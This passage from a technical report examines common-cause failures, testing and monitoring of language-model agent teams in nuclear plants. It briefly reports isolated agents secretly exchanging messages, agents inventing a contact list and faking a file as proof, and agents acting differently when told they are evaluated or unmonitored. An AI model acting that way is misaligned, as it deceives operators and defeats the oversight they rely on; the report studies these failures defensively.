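| 0.5 | 0.0050 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.0100 | 10 |

Even a β of 0.05 makes joint failure six times as likely as it would be if the agents failed independently. Once β is well above *p*, common causes account for nearly all joint failures, and the usual improvements help less than engineers might expect. Halving both agents' error rates would cut joint failures to a quarter if the agents were independent, but only to about half if β is 0.2. Adding a third agent with the same error rate and common causes would lower the probability that all the agents fail together from 0.0021 to 0.0020.

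The last figure relies on the beta-factor model's simplifying assumption that a common cause always disables every component. Nuclear analysts often use the alpha-factor model, which Bäckström and colleagues describe. For a group of three pumps, it gives separate probabilities to causes that disable two pumps and causes that disable all three. Both models assume the components are interchangeable, which is reasonable for identical pumps but less so for a drafter and a reviewer, which have different tasks and can have different error rates.

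A plant could avoid having to estimate β by measuring how often the reviewer fails when the drafter has already failed. In the example this is 0.002064/0.01, or about 21 per cent. The test needs the drafter's real errors, because the reviewer might catch 99 per cent of the errors that testers invent and insert into packages and still miss a fifth of the drafter's own. If the drafter's error rate is 1 per cent, it takes about 10,000 packages to collect 100 real errors.

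The same conditional probability matters after someone has found an error. According to Bäckström and colleagues, if one pump fails for an unknown reason, an analyst should raise the estimated chance that a similar pump has failed too, until the second pump passes a test. Staff who discover a faulty package should likewise become more suspicious of the reviewer. However, one successful test is weaker evidence of reliability for a language model than for a pump, because the model may answer differently on the next run.

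### Why agents have no accepted beta factor

For pumps and valves, analysts estimate common-cause parameters from records of past failures. Safety standards used in the process industries also give a method for deriving β for electronic equipment from its design features. The NRC groups components for common-cause analysis when they are similar in, for example, mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Two agents that run on one supplier's model and search one procedure library would belong in such a group, but there are no comparable failure records for estimating their common-cause parameters.

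Failure data are inadequate even for conventional digital controls. Liu, Ma and Lane reviewed US operating experience for the NRC in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (2026). Of 1,580 reports of safety-significant events from 2016 to 2023, 43 involved digital controls, and 20 of those were related to software. Digital failures caused 19 unexpected reactor trips in that period, about 5.6 per cent of all such trips. They also found 636 possible failures from 1997 to 2023 in a broader industry database.

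These records from operating plants are useful, but they seldom show how many devices were in service, how long each ran or how often the plant called on it. Without those totals, an analyst cannot turn a count of failures into a probability. In the broader database, the causes were also unknown for 88.5 per cent of hardware-related events and 61.2 per cent of software-related ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that the data can help analysts decide which failures to model but cannot yet support routine reliability estimates. The full study, the NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, also reviews beta factors from the oil and gas industry, but those describe industrial equipment, not software that interprets text.

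Language-model agents are harder to describe with a single number. A supplier may replace the model before a plant has recorded enough failures for an estimate, and a new prompt or tool can also change the agent's errors. "Failure" also needs a definition for each task, because overlooking a caution and misreading a valve number may have different causes.

β also depends on the cases that the agents meet. In an invented example, an agent and its reviewer make no errors on 90 per cent of packages, and each errs independently on a tenth of the difficult remainder. Each then has an overall error rate of 1 per cent, but they fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, ten times the figure for independence. This corresponds to a β of about 0.09, although the agents share nothing except the difficulty of the work. A plant with more unusual packages would have a different β for the same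 two agents.

Liu and colleagues also draw a distinction that applies well to agents. When redundant processors run the same faulty software, they have an internal common-cause failure, which a factor such as β can represent. When one digital failure affects several pieces of equipment or several operator actions, it is better to model the dependency explicitly. The outdated equipment record in the two-train example belongs in the second category. An analyst should include the record in the fault tree as an event that misleads both agents, because including it only in β would not show what needs to be fixed.

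### How often models make the same mistakes

Several recent studies have measured shared errors between language models, though none on plant work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on two large collections of benchmark results and on ratings of job applicants' résumés. Two versions of Meta's Llama, one built from the other, gave the same answer to 97 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87 per cent of their shared errors. Across the data, agreement was higher between models with common characteristics, and also between models that were both accurate.

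*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. Weak models may explain some of that shortfall, but independent mistakes would have cancelled out more often.

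The same test shows the dependence more clearly in the 1.6 per cent of questions that all 15 models got wrong. If equally accurate models had failed independently, each would have needed to be wrong on about 76 per cent of the questions to produce that result, since 0.76¹⁵ ≈ 0.016. The real models were wrong far less often, so they must have tended to fail on the same questions.

Repeating a question does not reliably reveal such errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with several of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got the same six questions wrong, and on the errors they shared, both suppliers' models tended to give the same wrong answer consistently. The sample is small, one comparison had only 12 shared errors and did not reach statistical significance, and some of the questions may be flawed. Still, the results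 are a reason for plants not to treat agreement between two suppliers' models as proof that an answer is correct.

None of these percentages is a β. If each question has one tempting wrong option, two models could fail independently and still always agree when both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure closer to what a risk analyst needs. It divides the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong, so it falls when the models fail on different questions.

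The estimate of β depends heavily on the measure used. Suppose the drafter and reviewer have *p* = 0.01 and β = 0.2, and always make the same mistake when both fail. Their agreement on shared errors is then 100 per cent, the chance that the second fails when the first has failed is 21 per cent, and the measure in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity* is about 12 per cent. Using 100 per cent as β would greatly overstate the risk, and using 12 per cent would understate it.

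### Different models, prompts and data

Using different models probably reduces shared errors, but nobody can yet say by how much in a plant. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *NRT-Bench* that four models had similar overall failure rates in a simulated control room, but their failures barely overlapped. The researchers provoked those failures deliberately, so the result doesn't provide a β for ordinary errors. The exam results are less encouraging, because models from different companies often chose the same wrong answer.

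*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity* reports that one can predict how often two models fail together by estimating how differently they produce their answers. If this held for plant tasks, a licence holder could compare possible reviewers before choosing one. The supplier's name would be a poor substitute for this comparison, as the Google and Writer models illustrate.

Better models may reduce joint failures less than their error rates suggest. *Correlated Errors* found more agreement on errors among accurate models. The study did not measure β, but if β rises as *p* falls, the two changes can cancel out. For example, if *p* halves from 0.01 to 0.005 while β doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the probability of joint failure stays at about 0.002. These figures are invented, but they show why a plant should measure the pair again after an upgrade.

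Agents that share a model can make different errors if their prompts differ. In Baek and colleagues' routing experiment, the supervisor made an error in every run under both the hybrid and the contextual instructions, but not under the strict ones. A supervisor with strict instructions would therefore have been a useful check on a supervisor with either of the others, but the hybrid and contextual supervisors would not have caught each other's error. Different wording helps only if it removes the cause of the error, which in this case was the misleading conversation.

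Giving agents separate data can reduce joint failures more than giving them separate models. Suppose, in the work-package example, that each agent errs in 1 per cent of packages, including 0.3 per cent because of an outdated equipment record they share. Both agents then fail together in at least 0.3 per cent of packages. Replacing the reviewer's model would not change this, but giving the reviewer a direct reading from the equipment would remove the shared cause, provided that the instrument does not feed the same record.

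The separation must also hold in operation. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had exchanged messages. A risk analyst therefore needs to verify independence in the running system rather than infer it from a design diagram.

### How the US regulator treats digital common causes

The NRC reviews digital controls without requiring a reliable β. Its guidance to reviewers, *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (BTP 7-19), deals with latent design defects, which are faults that remain unnoticed after design and testing until some plant condition triggers them in several redundant systems at once. Revision 9, from May 2024, was still the latest version in August 2026, according to the NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports*.

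The NRC's position is that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these failures are, but that engineers can analyse their effects. A company that wants to install a digital system therefore assumes that a common-cause failure has happened and examines whether the plant can cope. The policy has four points:

- The company assesses the defence in depth and diversity of the whole facility with the new system in place, in detail that matches the system's importance to risk.
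- It analyses each assumed common-cause failure with realistic plant conditions, a risk-informed method or both.
- It shows that the failure can reasonably be prevented or mitigated, or that it contributes little to risk. Otherwise the plant needs a diverse means of performing the same or another suitable function, one unlikely to fail from the same cause.
- The control room has independent and diverse displays and manual controls for critical safety functions, unless another approach gives comparable safety.

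The Commission, which heads the NRC, approved the risk-informed option in May 2023, giving probabilities a larger role than before. The option can be useful even if nobody can predict the likelihood of a failure, because an analyst can often decide whether the failure matters without an exact figure. In the work-package example, setting β to 1 gives ten faulty packages a year. If the plant would remain safe with ten, because people or interlocks stop the resulting work, the true value of β is not critical. If it would not, the plant needs another barrier or much better evidence of independence. Liu and colleagues also suggest such bounding cases for digital dependencies that are hard to quantify.

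BTP 7-19 lists three features that can make redundant digital systems fail together. The systems may have identical requirements or designs, run identical copies of software, or contain unidentified dependencies, unintended interactions or emergent behaviour. Two agents running on the same model are much like the second case. The overlapping releases of trains A and B resemble the third, although no component contained a defect in the usual sense.

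The depth of review depends on what a failure could do. A system that trips the reactor needs a detailed assessment, while a chiller that cools the control room usually needs less, because operators have other ways to control the temperature and can shut the plant down. If systems are connected, NRC reviewers apply the methods appropriate to the most safety-significant one. The same rule would be sensible for agents. For example, an assistant that summarises equipment records would need closer review if a second agent used its summary to release a cooling train.

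BTP 7-19 covers instrumentation and control, so it probably would not apply to an assistant that only searches documents, and a plant that used it for such an assistant would be doing so by analogy. An earlier NRC report gives a method for scoring how diverse a control system is, but no one has benchmarked the method, and the NRC advises against using the score as the only justification. A score for the difference between two language models would need the same caution.

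### Simulating human crews with language models

Risk assessments also need probabilities for human error. Analysts usually estimate these for one person performing a defined task, then adjust for conditions such as stress or time pressure. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *TEAM-SimHRA* that this approach cannot represent how crews fail together, for instance when a junior operator does not voice a concern. They use language models to simulate the crews in the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986.

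Each simulation has three agents: a senior figure with authority, a coordinator and an operator. All run on the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with prompts that set out each person's knowledge, duties, rank and behaviour under stress. The Three Mile Island simulation has 15 rounds of about ten minutes each, and the Chernobyl simulation has 12 rounds of about two minutes each. At the start of a round, the software gives the agents a description of what happened in the plant at that point in the real accident. The agents then speak in order of rank, and each reads the whole conversation before it answers.

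A fourth agent, the moderator, checks every round for behaviour that does not fit the history. If an agent acts out of character or finds the correct diagnosis too early, the moderator sends it a private correction before the next round. A report agent later reads the conversation and scores it on five measures. To pass the test of face validity, meaning that the run plausibly resembles the accident, a run has to meet every criterion that applies:

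| Measure | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns suppressed | At least 90% | At least 90% |
| Time to a correct diagnosis or action | 100–170 minutes | Never reached |
| Incorrect procedural decisions | 25–50% | At most 20% |
| Attachment to a wrong diagnosis, from 0 to 10 | At least 3 | Not used |
| Pressure passed down the ranks | Not used | Present |

Seven of the 30 Three Mile Island runs produced no usable scores, and 10 of the other 23 passed (43.5 per cent). One of the 20 Chernobyl runs produced no usable scores, and 10 of the other 19 passed (52.6 per cent). With so few runs, the approximate 95 per cent intervals are wide, at 26 to 63 per cent for Three Mile Island and 32 to 73 per cent for Chernobyl.

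All 22 failed runs missed the criterion for incorrect procedural decisions. Scores on this criterion ranged from 0 to 100 per cent in both accidents. Xiao and colleagues attribute the failures to unreliable scoring by the report agent and regard the pass rates as lower bounds. They may be right, since the other measures differed little between passing and failing runs. But the same report agent produced those measures, and they report no human scoring against which to check its judgements.

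The closest match to history may also come partly from the experiment's design. In the passing runs of Three Mile Island, the crew took 134.8 minutes on average to reach a correct diagnosis or action, compared with 138 in the real accident. Xiao and colleagues consider this an emergent result of the agents' interaction, but the plant events followed the historical timetable and the moderator discouraged early recovery. In pilot runs without a moderator, agents reached the correct diagnosis or began recovery much sooner than the real crew. Because the main runs all included the moderator, we cannot tell from them how much of the match came from the agents' interaction and how much from the moderator's corrections.

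Agents suppressed 100 per cent of concerns in every scored run, but this result also needs careful interpretation. Xiao and colleagues say that no prompt told an agent to hide its doubts. However, the prompts did specify tendencies to challenge or defer to authority, and the moderator corrected junior agents who challenged their superiors too firmly. The model's training data probably also included accounts of both accidents.

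The simulation could still help analysts think of ways a crew might go wrong, and Xiao and colleagues hope that better versions will eventually supply inputs to risk models that follow an accident as it develops. But the pass rate of 43.5 per cent measures how often a run resembled a crew that failed, not the probability that a crew fails. Both cases were also chosen because they ended in accidents. Estimating a failure rate would require data on other outcomes as well, including crews that faced similar faults and recovered.

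The numbers are even less informative about AI teams. The agents in TEAM-SimHRA play people, and the moderator steers them towards those people's mistakes. A plant would give its agents different instructions, live data and tools, and would want them to find the right diagnosis as early as possible. The pilot runs suggest that such agents might have recognised the problem at Three Mile Island sooner than the crew did. They might also fail in ways that no human crew would, particularly if all three ran on the same model and misread the same instrument.

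## Testing the whole system and monitoring it in service

Plants have no failure records for groups of AI agents, so a licence holder has to produce its own evidence by running the agents, their tools and the plant's staff together. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, explains that question-and-answer tests cannot replace such runs because failures of interaction often need several rounds to develop and spread. It recommends assembling the agents in a controlled environment as the organisation will deploy them, and starting with few agents and few permitted actions.

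### A test from start to finish

A test of the two-train plant could run as follows, again with invented details. The test team connects the maintenance agent and the test agent to a plant simulator, along with an alarm monitor, a procedure agent and a coordinator that briefs the staff. All five agents use the models, prompts and tools planned for service, and the equipment record keeps its ten-minute delay. A shift supervisor and two operators work in a simulated control room, and an instructor plays the technicians.

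Before the first run, the team sets a pass criterion based on the plant's state, requiring that at every moment at least one train can deliver 100 litres of water a second. The team checks this against the simulator's values for pumps and valves rather than the equipment record, which can list both trains as available during an overlap. The quality of the agents' answers doesn't affect the result, so a run with excellent briefings still fails if both trains are out of service.

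The team then plans the events. The work order is routine, and the team injects the rest:

| Time | Event | What the team checks |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The weekly work order makes both jobs due within the hour | Whether both trains leave service together |
| 09:10 | The equipment record stops updating | Whether the agents notice how old its entries are |
| 09:30 | The alarm monitor goes silent without reporting an error | Whether the coordinator reports the gap or assumes that there are no alarms |
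| 09:40 | The reactor trips and 200 alarms arrive within two minutes | Whether the staff notice a low cooling flow among them |
| 09:45 | The procedure library returns two revisions with different instructions for starting a pump | Whether the disagreement reaches the supervisor |

The first runs include only the work order. Later runs add one fault at a time, so that the team can tell which fault caused a failure, and then several together. The team repeats each version because agents that start from the same state can act differently. It also does some runs with the agents switched off to see whether the staff do better without them.

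Most of these faults come from Hildebrandt's list of useful tests, which also includes replays of past events and faulty transcripts of what operators said. Reid and colleagues would add corrupted messages and contradictory tool results, and record whether the group contains a fault, amplifies it or recovers from it. With the silent monitor, for example, the group contains the fault if the coordinator reports it and an operator takes over the alarm list, but amplifies it if the coordinator announces that no alarms are active and another agent releases a train because of this.

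### Tracing each decision

The pass criterion shows that a run failed but not why, and it can hide a near miss. In one run, the two agents might avoid overlapping only because they happened to start 11 minutes apart, even though nothing in the design prevents an overlap. The team therefore needs a trace of every message, tool call and change in the plant.

Park, McComb and colleagues (2026), in *A Traceable AI-Agent Operation Framework Using Graph-Based Procedures*, built such a log for a single agent on a nuclear simulator. The agent uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and chooses from 25 defined actions, such as adjusting a valve or moving to the next procedure step. A checking program accepts or rejects each proposed action before it reaches the simulator. For every proposal, the log records the time, the procedure step, the decision, the reason for any rejection, the state of the plant beforehand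 and, if the action was accepted, the state afterwards.

In a demonstration, the program accepted two actions and rejected four that the researchers had designed to fail. One would have set a feedwater valve to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another would have tripped the reactor at a step where the procedure didn't call for it. Because rejected proposals stay in the log, a reviewer can see what an agent tried to do as well as what it did. The demonstration shows only that the log works, and Park and colleagues make no claim about how well the agent operates. They also store the agent's explanation of each choice, but treat it as secondary evidence because it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

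The log for a group of agents also needs to record who sent and read each message, when the software assembled each context snapshot, how old every reading in the snapshot was, and which versions of the model and prompt were used. A reviewer could then open the test agent's snapshot from 09:06, see that it listed train A as available, and find the release at 09:00 that was missing from it.

Even a complete trace may not identify a single agent at fault. Reid and colleagues point out that some harm has no decisive step because it results from several actions that were each reasonable. The overlap is an example. An investigation that had to name one faulty agent would probably blame the test agent because it acted last, but retraining that agent would not fix the delay or the work order.

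### What to measure

Hildebrandt proposes several measures of how well a group of agents and people works together, but does not define them formally. A test team could define them like this:

| Measure | Possible definition |
|---|---|
| Detection time | Time from a relevant change in the plant until a correct report of it reaches an operator |
| Unsupported claims | Share of claims about the plant with no source, or with a source that does not support them |
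| Stale-context rate | Share of answers that rely on information that had changed by the time the answer arrived |
| Lost disagreements | Share of disagreements between agents that nobody settled and the summary left out |
| Human catch-up time | Time a returning operator needs to describe the situation correctly |
| Traceable recommendations | Share of recommendations for which an operator can find the evidence |

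"Lost disagreements" combines two of his measures, the rate of unresolved disagreements and the rate of omissions from summaries. Suppose the agents disagree five times in a run. They settle two of the disagreements, and the coordinator's summary mentions two more. The remaining one is lost, so the rate is 20 per cent. If that disagreement was about whether train B was in service, the supervisor could approve work on train A without learning that an agent had objected.

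Hildebrandt proposes measuring catch-up time by having operators leave an active workroom and return later. They then identify the plant's status, the unresolved issues, the evidence, any outdated assumptions and the decisions people need to make. The clock should stop only when their answers are correct, because an operator who has read a fluent but wrong summary may feel ready very quickly.

Hildebrandt reports no values for any of these measures. The KAERI experiments mainly measured completion, cost and whether the supervisor agent chose the right successor. Some of Hildebrandt's measures would be easy to add. The simulator records when each value changed, so a program could calculate the stale-context rate from the trace. Counting unsupported claims would take more work, because a reader has to compare each claim with its source. A language model could do part of this, but Reid and colleagues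 warn that a model used as a judge may share the errors of the agents it judges, so people would need to check a sample of its verdicts.

Assessors also have to read the measures together, because an agent that never says anything makes no unsupported claims, and its failure shows up only in its detection time. Hildebrandt suggests labelling each turn in a conversation by its function, such as observation, challenge, correction or synthesis, to show where the conversation went wrong. Repeated syntheses without new evidence, for example, may mean that the agents are becoming more convinced of a conclusion just by repeating it.

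### How many tests are enough

A test team that sees no failures will want to know what it may conclude. Let *p* be the probability that the system fails on a demand, meaning an occasion on which it has to work. If the tests are independent, a system with this failure probability passes *n* of them in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true figure is below *p*, the team needs so many tests that a system as bad as *p* would pass them all no more than 5 per cent of the time:

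(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

A single failure raises the number by more than half:

| Claim about failures per demand | Tests needed with no failure | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 29 | 46 |
| Below 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.001 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| Below 0.0001 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

If the team changes the agents to fix a failure, the earlier passes belong to a different system, so the count starts again.

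The least demanding of these claims corresponds to a target the nuclear industry already uses. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes a planned AI system that inspects X-ray images of welds. The system has to detect unacceptable defects with 90 per cent probability, at 95 per cent confidence. Finding all of 29 representative defects would be enough to show this, whereas a claim of 0.001 needs a hundred times as many tests.

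Staff time limits testing more than computing costs do. The KAERI team of agents cost 33 cents a run, so 3,000 runs would cost about 1,000 dollars at that rate. A crew that completed two scenarios a day on 200 days a year would need seven and a half years for 3,000 runs and 75 years for 30,000. The crew would also learn from the early runs, so the later ones would not be independent. Tests without a crew are faster but cover only the agents.

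Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made the classic case against relying on such tests in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered software that is allowed to fail only about once in a billion hours. By the same arithmetic, showing that it meets this limit takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. They also argued that redundancy does not solve the problem. Engineers could test two programs separately to a modest level and multiply their failure probabilities, but only if the programs fail independently, and showing independence by experiment takes as much testing as the original claim. The same objection applies to multiplying the failure probabilities of an agent and its reviewer.

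A Bayesian analysis can use what engineers know before testing begins, and how much this helps depends on how much they know. If they initially consider every value of *p* equally likely, the analysis saves them exactly one test. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, writing in the same year as Butler and Finelli, calculated that a system that has run for a certain time without failing has only about an even chance of running for the same time again, if nothing else is known about it.

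Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues later developed a more useful approach, published in 2011. It needs only a partial belief from the engineers and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose the engineers put a probability θ on the system never failing on this kind of demand. In the worst case, a system that can fail has a failure probability just above *p*. After *n* passes, the chance that the system is this bad is

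(1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

For *p* = 0.001 and θ = 0.9, about 750 passes, a quarter of the usual number, bring this down to 5 per cent. With θ = 0.5, the engineers still need about 2,900.

The argument therefore depends on whether assessors can justify a θ of 0.9. They might be able to for the small program that reserves cooling trains, because they can examine every path through its code. They have no comparable basis for a language model that reads open-ended text. The Bayesian replies help most when a plant entrusts its safety-critical decisions to simple software, and they do little to shorten the testing of the agents themselves.

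### When the count does not apply

The 3/*p* rule assumes that the tests resemble the demands of real operation. Runs with injected faults are deliberately harder, so they help find weaknesses but should not count towards the 3,000. They can still be used to set an upper limit on how much one fault contributes to the overall probability of failure. If delayed data affect 2 per cent of real demands and the system fails in at most 5 per cent of those, they contribute at most 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. About 60 runs with delayed data and no failures are enough to support this limit of 0.001, provided that the 2 per cent figure is right.

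A poor choice of scenarios can mislead a team more than too few tests. When the two agents act at random times, a release of train A has about a 0.2 per cent chance of overlapping with a release of train B. Under the weekly work order, the chance is 31 per cent. A team that spread its test releases randomly over a simulated year would accurately measure the first figure, which is about 160 times too low for the plant. Omitting scenarios has a similar effect. If one real demand in 200 involves a situation that the simulator never presents, and the agents always fail in it, the true failure probability is at least 0.005, however many other tests they pass.

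Simulators can also hide the problem that a test should expose. Many can be paused, which is convenient when a language model takes a minute to answer, but if the simulated plant stands still during that minute, the agent's snapshot of it cannot go out of date. Park and colleagues list delays, synchronisation and events that arrive out of step among the matters that still need validation in their simulator. For testing agents, a simulator with accurate physics and unrealistic timing may be worse than one with simplified physics that keeps running.

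Short scenarios also miss slow failures. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files, while each keeps its own long-term memory. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A test that clears the agents' memory after each one-hour run would never show this failure. Keeping the memory between runs might reveal it, but the runs would then not be independent. A plant needs both kinds of test, and only runs from a fresh start can count towards 3/*p*.

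Agents may also behave differently if their input reveals that they are in a test. Reid and colleagues describe a check in which testers repeat a case and change only what the prompt says about the setting, for instance that this is an evaluation or that nobody is monitoring. If the agent's actions change, the test results are a poor guide to how it will behave in service.

A model update has the simplest effect, because only the old version has passed the tests. Suppose those tests gave engineers 95 per cent confidence that the old version's failure probability is below 0.001, and they are 90 per cent sure that the update leaves this probability unchanged. If they assume that any change would raise it to 0.001 or more, their confidence that the new version is below 0.001 is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent, before any new tests. They might be able to justify the 90 per cent for a small correction,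 but they would have little reason to claim it for a new generation of the model with different training.

### Shadow operation and staged use

After simulator tests, a plant can run the agents in shadow operation, where they receive live data but the staff don't see their output. This exposes the agents, at little risk, to real records, which contain abbreviations and missing entries. Engineers can then compare the agents' proposals with what the staff decided.

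However, shadow operation can distort the results because nobody carries out the agents' proposals. If the maintenance agent proposes to release train A, the train stays in service and the record still lists it as available. The test agent then proposes to release train B. Both agents would do this every week, so the log would contain up to 50 apparent overlaps a year when the real figure is about 15. A separate copy of the record, updated with the agents' proposals, would correct this. No similar correction can show how the staff would have reacted to advice they never saw.

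The plant therefore has to introduce the agents in stages. ONR considers stricter controls sensible in early operation, while the AI's reliability is still uncertain, and accepts that operators may relax some of them once experience shows they are unnecessary. It advises designing the system from the start to allow such adjustments. In the weld-inspection proposal, a radiographer would examine every image in which the AI found an unacceptable defect, but only a sample of those it cleared. The sample matters because a missed defect would be among the cleared images.

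The size of that sample determines how much a plant can learn from it. The drafting and reviewing agents with a β of 0.2 let through about two faulty work packages in every 1,000. If staff recheck 5 per cent of 1,000 packages a year, they will find a faulty one about once in ten years. If they find no faults in a year's sample of 50 packages, the 3/*p* rule allows them to claim only that the fault rate is below 6 per cent. If they recheck all 1,000 and find none, they can claim a rate below 0.3 per cent. Plants therefore have a good reason to begin by rechecking every package.

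The people who check the agents need monitoring too. Reid and colleagues suggest tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each, how often they overrule the agents, and how many planted errors they catch. They also suggest giving reviewers past cases with plenty of time, then comparing the results with what reviewers catch under a normal workload. If reviewers find nine in ten planted errors when unhurried but five in ten on a busy shift, the plant should slow the agents down or add reviewers.

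### Silent and degraded agents

An agent can fail in service without anyone noticing. *Degradation and Recovery*, an undated design note on multi-agent systems for nuclear operation, distinguishes agents that report an error, agents that fall silent and agents that keep answering but give worse answers. A program can detect the first kind from the error message. To detect silence, the note proposes a heartbeat, a signal that each agent sends at regular intervals. A heartbeat proves only that the software is running, so an agent could send one every few seconds while working from an hour-old alarm list. Hildebrandt's display of when each agent last received information would help here, and he would also show the time of its last tool result.

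Declining quality is the hardest to detect. The plant can check for it by occasionally giving the agent cases with known answers. Suppose a healthy agent misses 1 per cent of these and a degraded one misses 10 per cent. If a single miss in a batch of 20 raises the alarm, the plant catches a degraded agent 88 per cent of the time, but 18 per cent of a healthy agent's batches cause false alarms. Waiting for two misses cuts false alarms to about 2 per cent of batches, but catches only 61 per cent of degraded agents in one batch. Larger batches can improve both figures, but they add more test traffic to a live system. The test cases also have to stay separate from real plant data, or another agent might act on one.

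Operators then need to know what the system has lost. *Degradation and Recovery* lists four fallback states, each with its own display: fewer agents, agents that all run on one model, a single agent, and no AI at all. It is particularly easy to overlook the loss of the agent that challenges the others, because the rest continue to work and may agree more readily. The note requires that operators can always do every task without AI. It reports no measurements, and a plant would have to test this by switching the agents off during simulator exercises.

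Restarting an agent creates a further risk because its context is then empty. The note suggests saving summaries from which the agent can recover information about the plant, but a summary from 10:00 may list a pump that technicians removed at 10:15. Reid and colleagues also propose returning agents to their last good state after an error. This has the same weakness in a plant, because restoring the agent's state does not return the valves to their earlier positions. A restarted agent should query the equipment again before anyone relies on its answers.

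### Deciding what to retest

Plants change constantly, and full retesting after every change would make agents unusable or tempt staff to leave changes unreported. ONR found that not every change requires complete revalidation. It recommends assessing whether a change affects the system's inputs, its data quality, the model's behaviour or any safety function that depends on it. Unintended changes, such as a gradual shift in the data, need the same assessment as planned ones.

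ONR reached this conclusion from two proposed uses of image analysis, and states that its report is not a formal regulatory position. In both, the model stays fixed after training and performs one task, so engineers can rerun a set of images and see which results have changed. An agent's output becomes another agent's input, and an assessment that stops at the modified agent repeats the mistake of a component review. For agents, the principle could work as follows:

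| Change | Why it matters | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | It can change any answer, and which errors the agents share | Repeat the whole-system tests and restart the statistical count |
| Reworded prompt | It can change when an agent acts or waits | Repeat the scenarios for this agent and for every agent that reads its output |
| New tool or permission | It adds commands that nobody has analysed | Update the hazard analysis, then test the new commands |
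| New agent | It reads and writes information that others use | Update the control structure and repeat the whole-system tests |
| New work schedule | It changes the timing of actions | Recalculate the overlaps and repeat the affected scenarios |
| Corrected title in the procedure library | It may change search results | Check that the same searches still return the right text |

The KAERI routing experiment showed that even small prompt changes deserve attention. The schedule belongs in the table because a plant that monitored only software versions would have missed the effect of the weekly work order.

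A supplier that runs the model on its own computers may update it without telling the plant. The licence holder can require a fixed version and advance notice of updates, and can run the same reference cases every day to detect changes in behaviour. ONR expects the supply chain to have traceable update procedures. It also foresees disputes over intellectual property when a plant asks a supplier for evidence about its model or training data.

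### Agents from different organisations

A plant's own agents may soon exchange messages with those of a pump manufacturer, a maintenance contractor or the electricity grid operator. The licence holder can then no longer inspect every prompt, stop every agent or read every log. Reid and colleagues call this arrangement, in which several organisations run their own agents under rules they have agreed on, federated governance. They warn that a plant can end up in this situation without deciding to. A system designed for messages from a supplier's staff becomes a multi-agent system across two companies once the supplier lets an agent reply.

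Messages in a fixed format help less between companies than within one. In an example from the report, two agents exchange an order for 18 units of coffee, dated 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent interprets this as 18 bags on 7 March, and the supplier's agent interprets it as 18 crates on 3 July. In a plant, a manufacturer's agent might mark a pump "available" when its repair is complete, while the maintenance agent takes the word to mean that the pump is connected and ready to start. Both messages would pass a format check. The companies have to agree on what each field means and then test whether their agents apply that meaning.

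Reid and colleagues propose joint exercises in a shared test environment, which the agreement would require every participant to attend. The manufacturer could connect its agent to the plant's simulator without handing over the model or the prompts. The team could then delay the agent's messages, send a wrong status or replace the agent with a newer version, and apply the same pass criterion as before, that one train can always cool the fuel. The agreement would also have to require the manufacturer to disclose model changes. Otherwise the plant could not know whether its own agent and the manufacturer's now ran on the same model.

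After an incident, investigators need to join the logs of all the companies. The report recommends a shared system of identities, so that each action can be traced to a responsible organisation, and a common log in which any later alteration is visible. Each company would electronically sign the records of its own agents. The signature prevents the company from later disowning a record, though it does not prove that the action took place. The companies' clocks also have to agree. If a contractor's clock runs seven minutes slow, the contractor's release of train B at 09:06 is logged at 08:59, before the release of train A at 09:00, and investigators start with the wrong order of events.

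These recommendations come from analysis, not from experience with plants. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, including online marketplaces, insurers and financial firms, they found that few deliberately connected their agents to one another, even internally. They also found little data on failures, because public databases mostly record dramatic incidents and companies rarely publish the mistakes they catch in time. Nuclear operators are better placed to collect this data, since they already share reports of minor events. If those reports included the model version, the prompt and the context snapshot, other plants could replay the failure with their own agents.

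## Limiting what the agents can do to the plant

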